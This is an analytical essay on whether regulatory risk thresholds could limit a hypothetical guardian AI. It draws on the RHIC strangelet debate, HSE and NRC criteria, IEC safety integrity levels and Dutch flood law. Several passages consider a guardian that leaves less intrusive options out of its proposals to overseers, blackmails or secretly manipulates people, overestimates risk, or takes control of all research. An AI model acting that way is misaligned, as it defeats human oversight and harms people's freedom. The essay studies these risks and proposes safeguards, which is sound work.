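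Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to address a different problem. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet made there might fly on and break up against other nuclei. RHIC's beams would collide head-on, which might leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar and his co-authors therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the risk from RHIC to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. The paper called this bound "safe and stringent".

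That argument had a gap too. A strangelet that lasted for more than a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before a star could form would leave the stars intact, yet it could start to grow in a laboratory. Jaffe and colleagues considered this contrived, but conceded that observation alone gave no wholly satisfactory bound. They pointed out that an assumption that removes a bound does not make the disaster more likely. Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, agreed that such gaps do not weaken the theoretical arguments.

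### From radiation policy to one in a quadrillion

Kent's main complaint was that both groups had called their bounds reassuring without asking how small a bound needed to be. With six billion people alive at the time, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 10⁻⁵ risk to 60,000. If RHIC had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, no government would have allowed it to run, whatever its scientific value. If a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain, a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ did not on its own show that RHIC was safe.

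Álvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the supernova argument, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He had a point if he meant that the result, 120 deaths, was not a forecast. A bound is only an upper limit on the risk, and Kent stressed that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct. But anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance has to be willing to proceed even if the risk is that high.

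In their first version, the Brookhaven reviewers had called bounds as weak as 1 in 5,000 "a comfortable margin of error". In response to the criticism, they removed the phrase and added that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent thought this scientifically adequate but troubling as policy, because he understood that the US government had authorised the collider based on the first version.

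To find out what an acceptable limit might be, Kent began with British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below 1 in a million a year for the people most at risk. An accident at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people, so Kent used five. The policy then implies a limit of

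0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 expected deaths a year

Dividing by six billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a quadrillion, on the chance of an event that kills everyone. Kent treated this as the least strict limit consistent with the waste policy, since any aversion to large disasters would lower it further.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. The Board's figures limit individual risk and do not normally change with the number of people exposed. Kent turned one of them into a limit on expected deaths by choosing a group of five, but the groups at risk range from a few people to a few hundred. With 300 deaths instead of five, the same steps give 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The Board also had an absolute ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the figure Kent used. HSE's extended line gives 10⁻¹² because it starts from 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, which is 2,000 times as many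 expected deaths as in Kent's example.

Kent considered the objection that this method ignores benefits. He accepted that a cost-benefit analysis might justify a higher limit, but said that RHIC's defenders would then have to argue that the experiment was worth the risk, whereas they had argued that the risk was negligible. Others objected that limits this low would halt science. He answered that nobody had tried to meet them, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk. That may be true of a collider, whose risk can be estimated mostly from known laws of physics, but it is much less plausible for engineered diseases or AI, where the risk depends on what people decide to do.

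### What a yearly limit becomes over time

The limits discussed so far cover different periods. Compton's limit applied to one test, the RHIC bounds to ten years and the regulators' limits to one year. Yearly limits look stricter than they are because the risk accumulates over the years.

| Yearly chance | Over the AI Nanny's 200 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 percent | Over 99.99 percent |
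| 1 in 10,000 | 2 percent | 63 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |

For one person, HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to only 0.8 percent over an 80-year life. Humanity has no known lifespan, so the same annual risk to everyone would keep adding up.

Dar and colleagues overlooked how risk adds up over time when they wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time is 63 percent. A limit on the risk from each event also lets the total risk grow as events are repeated. Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, and if each had carried a risk at Compton's limit of three in a million, the total risk would have been about 0.6 percent.

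A limit that falls over time would solve the problem. If θ starts at 1 in 10,000 and drops by 1 percent every year, the yearly risks add up to

0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01

so the total stays at about 1 percent however long the guardian operates. The regulators' criteria contain no such schedule, although ALARP can have a similar effect if precautions keep getting cheaper.

### The asteroid test

Humanity differs from a factory's neighbours in more than time. The criteria also rest on six assumptions that hold reasonably well around a chemical plant, but some of them cannot hold when the risk is to all of humanity.

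HSE and the NRC both compared a new risk with a background risk. Extinction also has a background risk, though it is poorly known. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural risk. Applying the NRC's 0.1 percent to the lower figure gives 10⁻¹² a year, which happens to match HSE's extended line.

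Kent rejected the test. He argued that although everyone alive will die of something within about 120 years, an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that those deaths were lost among the natural ones. Governments may also learn to deflect asteroids, which would shrink the background risk. The best reply is that the NRC used the 0.1 percent to limit the added risk from an industry that also had to be worth having, and never treated a small share as a sufficient excuse.

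So this assumption can be repaired only by deciding which background risks count. If human-made dangers are included and come to 1 in 1,000 a year, a limit of 0.1 percent of the total is 1 in a million a year, a million times more lenient than the 10⁻¹² from the asteroid comparison. A guardian AI required to bring the risk from all causes below 10⁻¹² a year would also have to defend the planet against asteroids, which alone pose a greater risk than that.

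### Nobody left to learn or to compensate

Regulators expect to learn from accidents, as the NRC did from Three Mile Island, and to correct their mistakes. Nobody could do this after an extinction. AI Impacts points out that scientists could not test the atomic bomb's extinction risk by experiment, because nobody would survive to observe a bad result.

The best reply is that people can learn from smaller failures and careful trials. In 1974 a committee of biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created deadly germs. Other biologists complied, although many disagreed. A conference at Asilomar in California the next year let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which the authorities relaxed as the experiments proved mostly safe. Paul Berg, who chaired the committee, said in 2007 that they had overestimated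 the risks but had no data at the time. Starting strict and relaxing later works when a danger has mild forms that give a warning, but a strangelet has no mild form, and an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control might not have one either.

Compensation raises a related problem. After an industrial accident, people elsewhere can treat the injured, support bereaved families and make the company pay. Nobody would be left to do any of this after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

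People could be compensated in advance for a risk to everyone. Workers receive wages for the risks they run, and everyone could in principle receive a share of the benefits of a dangerous technology. In one way, a universal risk is fairer than the risk from a chemical plant, because the people who impose it also bear it. But they may also receive most of the benefits. RHIC, for example, offered physicists a great deal and most other people very little. Advance payment also does nothing for people who would refuse the bargain or who are born too late to be paid.

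### A limit to the loss, and a price for it

A limit line works only if someone can say how large the loss is. If we count only people now alive, the loss is at most 8.2 billion deaths, and the formulas give definite answers. Kent also mentions losses he could not measure on the same scale, such as those of every other species and the record of human culture.

If future people count, the criteria may not give a usable ceiling on risk. AI Impacts cites an analysis that estimates between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴ future people, for which Kent's method would give yearly limits between about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁶⁰. No safety argument could show that a risk is that small, so these limits would be as useless to a guardian as θ = 0.

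Aviation offers a way to avoid this problem. Its standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is the same whether an airliner has 50 seats or 500. A regulator could likewise treat extinction as a separate category, with a fixed limit that did not depend on the number of deaths. That would fix the criterion, but the regulator would have to give up the calculation that was supposed to justify the number.

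ALARP needs a monetary value for preventing a death as well as an upper limit on risk, and the regulators' method of valuing safety works better for extinction risk than one might expect. At £2 million for each fatality prevented, the lives of everyone on Earth come to £16,400 trillion, nearly 200 times the world's yearly output and more than anyone could pay. But the £2 million figure describes small payments for small reductions in risk, so nobody has to pay the total. Cutting the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a million would be worth £16.4 billion, or £2 per person.

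The method fails when the reduction in risk is large. Removing a 1 in 100 chance of extinction would be worth £20,000 per person, about twice the world's average yearly output per head, and a disproportion factor of 10 would raise that to £200,000. The solution is to ask how much people could actually give up instead of multiplying. The £2 million is also a British figure, and people in poorer countries can afford to pay far less for the same reduction. And the figure includes only what people would pay to avoid their own deaths, though most would presumably pay something more to prevent the deaths of their children and everyone else at the same time.

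### People not yet born

The criteria count deaths, so they leave out people who are never born because of a disaster. This hardly matters for an accident at a chemical plant, because the survivors go on having children. In an extinction, the people who are never born could far outnumber the dead.

Kent made a rough estimate of how much this would change. He assumed a population of 10 billion, lives of 100 years and a billion more years in which the Earth stays habitable:

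10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

That is 10 million times the present population in his round figures, so his limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. He left out settlement of other planets, which would lower the limit further. He was also optimistic in supposing that humanity might last as long as the Earth.

In support, Kent cited the Radiological Protection Board's rule that people living at any future time deserve at least as much protection as people alive now. The rule does not quite establish his conclusion, because it does not imply that failing to bring a person into existence is a loss of the same kind as harming someone who will exist. It forbids, for example, leaving waste that would poison somebody in the year 3000. Kent saw the difficulty and asked whether the loss would fall on the people who never exist or on those of us deprived of descendants. He thought it would fall on both,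 but conceded that each answer raises problems.

He also proposed a test comparing two disasters, one that kills everyone and one that kills almost everyone but leaves the planet habitable. The death tolls are nearly equal, so anyone who thinks the first is far worse must be giving great weight to people who do not yet exist, or to something else that would end with humanity.

Economists have a standard way to keep such sums finite, which is to give less weight to benefits the further off they are. With a population of 8.2 billion and lives of 100 years, 82 million people are born each year. If each year's births count for 1.5 percent less than those of the year before, all future lives together are worth

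82 million ÷ 0.015 ≈ 5.5 billion

present ones. The loss from extinction then rises by about two thirds instead of 10 million times, and the limit barely moves. But the same discount makes one death today count for more than three million deaths in a thousand years, which the Board's rule on equal protection would not allow.

The omission can therefore be corrected by calculation in either direction, but the results differ by a factor of millions. Kent thought people had debated the question too little for anyone to know the majority view, and he warned both sides that policy on catastrophes might have to follow a majority that disagreed with them.

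## Would a risk threshold keep a guardian's interventions limited?

Even if people settled these disagreements and gave a guardian AI a figure for θ, the figure alone would not determine how much the guardian intervened, because regulators attach different duties to their figures. Most of those duties fall on companies that create a danger, whereas a guardian would mainly deal with dangers that others create. Its closest counterpart in engineering is a protective system, such as a refinery's emergency shutdown equipment or a sea barrier.

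### Sizing a shutdown system

A process plant has ordinary controls that keep the levels and pressures in its tanks and pipes where they should be. It may also have a separate safety system, made up of sensors, a logic unit and valves, that shuts the process down when something goes wrong. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover these safety systems, IEC 61508 for industry in general and IEC 61511 for process plants. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires designers to work out how much each safety function must reduce the risk.

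The calculation starts from the number of "demands", the occasions when the system must act to prevent an accident.

required probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident frequency ÷ demand frequency

Suppose that mistakes during deliveries would overfill a fuel tank 0.05 times a year, that every overfill would cause a fatal explosion if nothing stopped the flow, and that the company tolerates one such explosion in 100,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail with a probability of

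0.00001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.0002

or 2 times in every 10,000 demands. It has to make explosions 5,000 times rarer. IEC sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | How many times rarer accidents become |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
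| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The tank needs a SIL 3 system, or a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system working together. IEC tells designers to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because that reliability is hard to achieve and to maintain over a plant's life. It tells them to consider first whether they can make the process itself safer or add other layers of protection. IEC permits nothing above SIL 4. To reduce a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 to the 1 in 10¹² on HSE's extended line, a guardian would need to make extinction 10 billion times less likely. That is 100,000 times the largest risk reduction in the table.

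The standards do not set the tolerable frequency. Each company must choose its own, usually at board level, according to The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems* (2009), which refers companies to HSE's limits. In Britain, meeting the target does not complete the process. Under the Energy Institute's *Guidance on safety integrity level determination for safety instrumented systems* (2020), engineers choose a target frequency, derive a provisional SIL, test how sensitive it is to their assumptions, and then show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

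IEC calls for the safety system to be separate from the plant's ordinary controls. If one type of sensor both controls the level in a tank and triggers the shutdown, a single fault can make the tank overfill and keep the shutdown system from detecting it. A guardian AI built in the same way as the AI systems it polices would have this weakness. IEC also requires an emergency stop that lets a person shut the process down without the logic unit, and it requires at least one senior assessor who did not work on the design.

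### The cost of acting needlessly

A safety system can also shut a plant down when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists the consequences as lost production, stress on equipment and new hazards during restart. Cautious design makes these trips more common. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen, 2016) notes that most safety systems also shut the process down when one of their own parts fails or loses power.

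Suppose a sensor misses 1 in 100 real overfills and gives one false alarm every ten years. An engineer can add a second sensor in two ways. The figures below assume that the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Real overfills missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | One in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can shut the plant | 1 in 10,000 | One in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | About 1 in 50 | Almost none |

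If real overfills happen only once in 20 years, the second arrangement would cause four false shutdowns for every necessary one. The engineer cannot choose between these arrangements on missed overfills alone, so IEC also requires designers to state a maximum rate of false shutdowns. For a guardian, θ limits the disasters that get through, but there is no corresponding limit on needless interventions.

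### Dutch flood defences

The Netherlands has worked out how reliable protective systems must be for much of the country. Since 2017 Dutch law has contained flood standards designed to keep the yearly risk of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind the main dikes. The government's Delta Programme for flood protection and water supply aims to achieve this by 2050. The legal limit for homes near hazardous sites is ten times stricter, at 1 in a million.

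ENW, the country's expert network on flood protection, explains how engineers turn the limit into a requirement for each stretch of dike:

individual risk = yearly chance of a flood × chance that a flood kills a person who is there × share of people not evacuated

In a large, deep polder (low-lying land enclosed by dikes), a flood might kill 1 in 100 of the people present. If nobody can leave in time, the yearly chance of a flood must be no more than 1 in 1,000. A small, deep polder fills faster, so a flood might kill 1 in 10, and the yearly chance must be no more than 1 in 10,000. If 90 percent of its residents can leave before the flood, the limit is 1 in 1,000 there too.

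The law combines this limit with a cost-benefit test. Economists find the level of protection at which the cost of the dikes plus the expected damage is lowest, counting each death as a loss of €6.7 million. The stricter result becomes the basis for the standard. The individual limit determines the standard for about a third of the country's 234 dike segments. For six segments, the government also considered how many people one flood might kill.

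Unlike HSE's limits, the Dutch calculation accounts for false alarms. It includes the inconvenience and lost income of people who leave home, and assumes that only one in five evacuees would have been flooded. But people can go home after a needless evacuation, and everyone can see whether the flood came.

The Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam works like a shutdown system. According to the Port of Rotterdam, it stays open to ships until the water is about to reach 3 metres above the national datum. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Maeslant Barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017) reports that it must close correctly 99 times out of 100. If storms require it to close once in ten years, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. The barrier protects a major city, yet it is only as reliable as a very good SIL 1 system. Dikes behind it provide a second layer of protection.

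### An invented guardian

To compare the regulators' rules, suppose humanity faces a 1 in 100 chance of extinction each year and a guardian can choose one of five levels of intervention. Each level includes those above it in the table and cuts the remaining risk tenfold.

| Level | What the guardian does | Yearly risk that remains, R | Risk removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches public data and sales of dangerous materials, and warns governments | 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |
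| Inspection | Searches laboratories and data centres | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 |
| Blocking | Stops particular experiments and shipments | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Surveillance | Tracks everyone's movements and messages | 1 in 1 million | 9 in 1 million |
| Control | Decides what research anyone may do | 1 in 10 million | 9 in 10 million |

Nobody would know these probabilities so precisely, and real interventions would not form such a neat series. The example assumes that the guardian estimates every risk correctly, which is the most favorable case for each rule.

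### Under a fixed limit

A guardian with a fixed risk limit, θ, chooses the least intrusive level of intervention that keeps the risk of catastrophe, R, at or below θ. This rule limits its interventions, but how far they go depends on which regulator's figure its designers adopt as θ. Because the catastrophe would kill everyone, R is also each person's individual risk, so published limits on individual risk apply directly.

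| Source of the figure | θ | Where the guardian stops |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Inspection |
| Dutch flood standard | 1 in 100,000 | Blocking |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million | Surveillance |
| The NRC's objective for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million | Control |
| Russell's limit for extinction | 1 in 100 million | No level is enough |

All of these figures are defensible, and people tolerate the first four without much complaint. Yet the first would subject most of the world's laboratories to inspections at most, while the fourth would put an AI in charge of all research. When a company moves from HSE's upper limit to its lower one, it buys better equipment, but the same change would lead this guardian to monitor everyone.

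### Under ALARP

ALARP adds a duty to keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £2 million for each death prevented, cutting the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in a million is worth £16.4 billion a year, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises the justified cost to about £160 billion. With the same factor, cutting the risk by 1 in 1,000 would justify £164 trillion, about twice what the world produces in a year. No precaution could cost that much, so none that reduced the risk by 1 in 1,000 could be rejected under ALARP.

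The next table applies this calculation to the invented guardian.

| Step | Highest yearly cost that ALARP would justify | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| To monitoring | £1,480 trillion | £180,000 |
| To inspection | £148 trillion | £18,000 |
| To blocking | £14.8 trillion | £1,800 |
| To surveillance | £1.48 trillion | £180 |
| To control | £148 billion | £18 |

If cost means only the money needed to run the system, a capable AI might well carry out the last two steps for less than these sums. ALARP would then require control of all research even though the risk was already at 1 in a million, the level at which HSE usually stops asking for further reductions.

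A defender of ALARP could reply that the loss of freedom is a cost too. If people value freedom of research at more than £18 each a year, the guardian must stop at surveillance, and if they value their privacy at more than £180, it must stop at blocking. This would restrain the guardian, but it depends on prices that no safety regulator publishes. Researchers who tried to estimate them might get low answers, since many people let companies track them in return for free services. A smaller disproportion factor, such as 2, would lower the £18 and £180 limits to £3.60 and £36. Counting the 10¹⁷ future lives that Kent estimates would instead raise the justified costs by a factor of roughly 10 million, and no plausible price for liberty would then stop the guardian.

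One objection to these sums is that people cannot pay for very large reductions in risk. This objection does not apply to the last steps, which bring tiny reductions at a price people could afford. The standard method of valuing safety is therefore most reliable where it supports the most intrusive measures.

### When the guardian must prove its case

The NRC's backfit rule makes the regulator show that a new requirement would bring a substantial gain in safety and be worth its cost. Suppose the guardian must show the same for each intervention, and that "substantial" means reducing risk by at least 1 in 10,000 a year, the reduction that the NRC's staff treat as clearly substantial for core damage.

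Monitoring and inspection pass easily. Blocking narrowly fails because it would remove only 9 in 100,000. Inspection leaves a total risk of 1 in 10,000, and even controlling all research could not remove quite all of it. The guardian therefore stops at inspection unless its overseers accept a special argument for going further.

This rule restrains the guardian more than ALARP does, but the result depends on how the guardian packages its proposals. It could propose going directly from monitoring to control of all research. The package would remove a risk of almost 1 in 1,000 and pass the screen, although nine tenths of the benefit would come from inspection alone. At £2 million a life and with no disproportion factor, the package would also justify a cost of about £2,000 per person. Overseers would therefore need to compare every proposal with the next less intrusive one. If the guardian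 wrote the list of alternatives, it could leave out the less intrusive ones.

Stopping at inspection also leaves ten times as much risk as blocking would. With 8.2 billion people alive, the difference is 738,000 expected deaths a year. A guardian bound by this rule would have to accept that loss even if blocking had almost no downside.

### As a protective system

Designers could also write a specification like the one for the fuel tank. Dangerous projects that would cause extinction if nobody stopped them arise 0.01 times a year in the example. With θ at 1 in 100,000, the guardian may miss

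0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000 of them, which puts it at the top of SIL 2. That is the performance of blocking, so the target frequency gives the same answer as the fixed limit. What differs is the rest of the specification. IEC requires designers to define what triggers each safety function, what the system then does, how operators can override it and how they reset it afterwards. A guardian designed in this way could not take control of all research, because that is a permanent policy rather than a response to a particular danger.

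A guardian with a risk threshold could still watch everyone. A plant's safety system reads its sensors all the time, and IEC limits how often the system may shut the plant down but not how much it may measure, because measuring a plant doesn't raise privacy concerns. Under the same rules, surveillance would count as measurement, so the specification would need a separate limit on what the guardian could observe.

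The limit on spurious trips is the most attractive part of the model, but it would be hard to apply. If real dangers arise once a century and the guardian may act needlessly once every ten years, ten of its eleven interventions in an average century will be mistakes. That may be acceptable if a mistake delays a shipment, but not if it destroys a country's data centres, so the limit would have to vary with the harm each kind of intervention does.

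Overseers would also have trouble counting a guardian's mistaken interventions. When a safety system shuts down a plant because it wrongly detects a full tank, an engineer can look into the tank and see the error. But when a guardian stops an experiment, nobody finds out what the experiment would have done. Inspectors could check whether the laboratory had the virus that the guardian reported, but not whether the work would have led to a weapon five years later.

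A plant also has a safe state, usually with the process shut down. The world has no equivalent, since stopping work on viruses would also stop work on vaccines. IEC asks designers to look for states that are safe one at a time but dangerous together, as when several units release gas into the same flare system. Once a safety system has shut a process down, IEC normally requires it to stay down until somebody resets it. If a guardian followed that rule, every restriction would last until people were confident enough to lift it.

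### When the danger grows

So far the background danger has stayed at 1 in 100. If it rises, a guardian with a fixed limit must intervene more to keep R at the same level. Suppose θ is 1 in 100,000 and the danger doubles every ten years. Blocking is only just enough at the start, so the guardian soon has to move to surveillance, which is enough until the danger has grown tenfold, after about 33 years. Control of all research is then enough for another 33 years, after which no level of intervention meets the limit. Even with θ unchanged, an AI Nanny with a 200-year term would run out of options about a third of the way through.

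The Dutch already have this problem with the Maeslant storm surge barrier. Rising water will make the barrier close more often, and according to *Improving the reliability of the Maeslant barrier in the Delta21 configuration*, a study from Delft University of Technology, the extra use will wear its parts and make it less reliable. Both effects increase the flood risk, which depends on how often the barrier must close multiplied by how often it fails to. If it had to close every year and failed 1 time in 50, it would let the sea through once in 50 years instead of once in 1,000.

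In September 2026, Co Verdaas, the official in charge of the Delta Programme, called for the Netherlands to at least double its spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation, from about 1 percent of GDP. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that he also wanted preparations to begin for replacing the barrier. He warned that technology alone would not be enough and that people in the most vulnerable areas would have to change how they use their land. Farmers may have to grow different crops where salt water is creeping in.

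Most of the main Dutch flood defences do not yet meet the country's own standard. About 2,000 kilometres of dikes may need work, and by the Delta Programme's count, the authorities have strengthened or cleared 219 kilometres since 2014. About 80 percent of residents had the basic level of protection in 2020, and the programme expects only 82 percent to have it by 2029. It estimates that its measures for 2015 to 2050 will cost about €38 billion, against a budget of about €29 billion.

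These delays leave people in danger, but they also show that voters and finance ministers can resist a safety standard when it becomes expensive. They can delay the standard without repealing it and decide each year how much to spend on it. A competent guardian would meet the limit on time, so they would lose that choice.

A fixed limit could also lead a guardian to intervene less. If better vaccines and air filters cut the danger tenfold, the guardian should move from blocking back to inspection, but it would have to notice that the danger had fallen. IEC requires plant operators to compare the actual number of demands on a safety system with the number they assumed, and a guardian could count the dangerous projects it found. But if it expects one a century and finds none in 50 years, it has learned very little, because even if its estimate was right, there was a 61 percent chance of finding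 none.

### When the estimate is too cautious

A guardian that overestimates the danger can intervene more than its threshold requires. Even a little caution about each factor can produce a large overestimate, because risk estimates multiply several uncertain factors. For example, a guardian might estimate how many people could build a deadly virus, what share of them would want to, and their chances of getting the materials, making the virus work and spreading it worldwide. If it doubles each of these five factors to be safe, its risk estimate will be 32 times too high. Blocking would then appear to leave a risk of 32 in 100,000, and surveillance a risk of 3.2 in 100,000. With θ at 1 in 100,000, only control of all research would appear to be enough. The true risk under that control would be 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower than the threshold requires.

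People's estimates of some of these factors differ by much more than twofold. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique of a well-known argument for worldwide surveillance, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If one person in a million does, there are 8,200 of them, and if one in 100 million does, there are 82. In the invented example, that hundredfold difference would change the intervention by two levels.

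Industrial safety rules encourage pessimism, and HSE asked the Canvey Island team to err that way. Unless a control system meets IEC's standard, designers may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record. This makes sense in a plant, where people can die if designers are too optimistic, and excess caution usually only costs money. An overcautious guardian would take away people's freedom, but IEC's rules don't stop designers from assuming too high a failure rate.

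One remedy is to require averages instead of cautious figures, as the NRC's safety goal policy does. Averages help with deliberate exaggeration but are still sensitive to extreme possibilities. If there is a 90 percent chance that the yearly danger is 1 in 1,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10, the average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

or about 1 in 92. The guardian would act on a danger eleven times greater than the one that probably exists. That is the right figure for someone who wants to minimise expected deaths, so the guardian would not be making a mistake. It would simply intervene more the less it knew.

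### The choice of means

A limit on R does not restrict how the guardian meets it. The guardian could prevent a dangerous experiment by publicly refusing a permit or by blackmailing the scientist, and both might leave the same risk. The rule that the guardian must choose the least intrusive option excludes blackmail only if the measure of intrusion counts it properly. If intrusion were measured by how much people complain, secret manipulation might score better than an open refusal. Other ways to limit optimisation would not exclude blackmail either. Quantilization, for example, gives every option above some threshold a chance of selection, according to *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024).

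A recent proposal for a guardian relies on a mandate instead of a risk threshold. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an AI alignment researcher, describes a superintelligent AI (ASI) whose role is "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace". It would stop invasions and large-scale biological attacks but leave ordinary crime to governments. If a country ignored a warning and prepared to invade its neighbour, the AI would destroy the invading country's weapons without injuring anyone. The major powers would agree on the AI's duties in advance and could change them later only by consensus.

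The list of duties still grows quickly. To protect its own position, the night watchman would have to prevent or audit training runs that might produce a rival. It would also stop countries from claiming parts of space too early, prevent AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and block extortion in negotiations. One reader added that propaganda written by a superintelligence might be catastrophic too, but that the night watchman would then have to decide which kinds of influence were legitimate. Each addition is reasonable if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because almost anything important affects their probability. A risk threshold would not shorten the list, because it limits how much risk the guardian removes without restricting which parts of life it may enter.

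### Possible repairs

The simplest improvement is to count the danger the guardian itself creates. Suppose this danger grows tenfold with each step, because the guardian has more power it could misuse and people are less able to stop it.

| Level | Risk from others | Risk from the guardian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Inspection | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 9,900 |
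| Blocking | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Surveillance | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Control | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Now even a minimiser stops at blocking, because every further step makes people less safe. A guardian following ALARP stops there too, since a step that increases the total risk has no benefit to justify it. But no level meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 any longer, so people would have to accept 1 in 50,000 or find another way to reduce the danger.

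The correction depends on accurate figures in the third column, and a guardian might misjudge its own faults. If it underestimated those figures a hundredfold, surveillance would appear to be the safest level, with a total risk of 1 in 500,000, but the true total would be five times higher than under blocking. Counting the guardian's risk also doesn't protect liberty itself, because a perfectly trustworthy guardian would have nothing in the third column and could go all the way to control.

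Designers could therefore add a fixed limit on means, for example by forbidding surveillance, deception and violence whatever the risk. This limit would hold even if every probability estimate were wrong. But if the danger rose tenfold and the guardian could do no more than block, R would rise to 1 in 10,000, above θ, and the guardian would have to leave it there. People who supported the limit would have to endorse that outcome too.

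The work could also be divided among several systems. The night-watchman proposal suggests that one system could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision is within the mandate, and a third could carry it out. Separate guardians might also handle biological threats, dangerous AI and diplomacy. This follows IEC's preference for several modest layers over a single extremely reliable one, and no part would need as much power as a complete guardian. However, the parts would have to be independent, and checking that an action is permitted does not establish that it is necessary.

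Restrictions could also expire unless people renewed them, which reverses IEC's rule that a plant stays shut until someone resets it. A guardian's false alarms would then do only temporary harm. But a real danger may outlast the restriction, and a patient group could wait for the restriction to end.

Dutch flood law offers a way to involve people before a limit is broken. It gives each stretch of dike two figures, the maximum permissible chance of flooding and a stricter "alert value". When an assessment finds that a dike has passed the alert value, the authorities must inform the minister and can start to plan improvements while the dike is still safe enough. The government must also reconsider the standards every 12 years. Similarly, when R passed an alert value set below θ, a guardian would have to report this and propose options. People would then decide whether to allow more intervention,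 reduce the danger in another way or raise θ.

That would keep a growing danger from automatically expanding the guardian's powers. The arrangement also needs enough time between the alert and the limit for people to reach a decision. If the alert value is half of θ, they have as long as the danger takes to double, which could be ten years or six months. They would rely on the guardian to tell them how fast the danger was growing.

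## Who sets these numbers, and could anyone set one for a guardian?

Any plan that lets people raise or lower θ needs someone with the authority to change it. HSE in Britain and the NRC in the United States each took about six years to settle their figures (1986–1992 and 1980–1986). Both worked under laws that already governed the people who would face the risk. A guardian AI would protect and restrict people in every country, and no legislature makes laws for all of them.

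### The Sizewell B inquiry

In the early 1980s the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build a type of reactor new to Britain at Sizewell. Sir Frank Layfield heard evidence on 340 days between 1983 and 1985. He recommended approval, but thought the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged a reactor to be safe. As HSE recounts, he thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He wanted HSE to publish guidelines as a first step, so that the public, experts and Parliament would have something definite to respond to.

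After HSE published its first version, Michael Barnes examined it at his inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. He largely accepted it as a clear and accurate account of the risks, but his review led HSE to adopt a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations. The 1992 revision took account of the inquiry and the public's comments.

The participants had unequal resources. At Sizewell, the government refused to pay the objectors' costs, while the Board could spend a state company's money on lawyers and experts. No one voted on the figure of 1 in 10,000. HSE wrote that judgements about tolerable risk belong to the people who bear the risk and not to experts alone, but its own officials led the working group that drafted the document.

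### Six years of drafts in Washington

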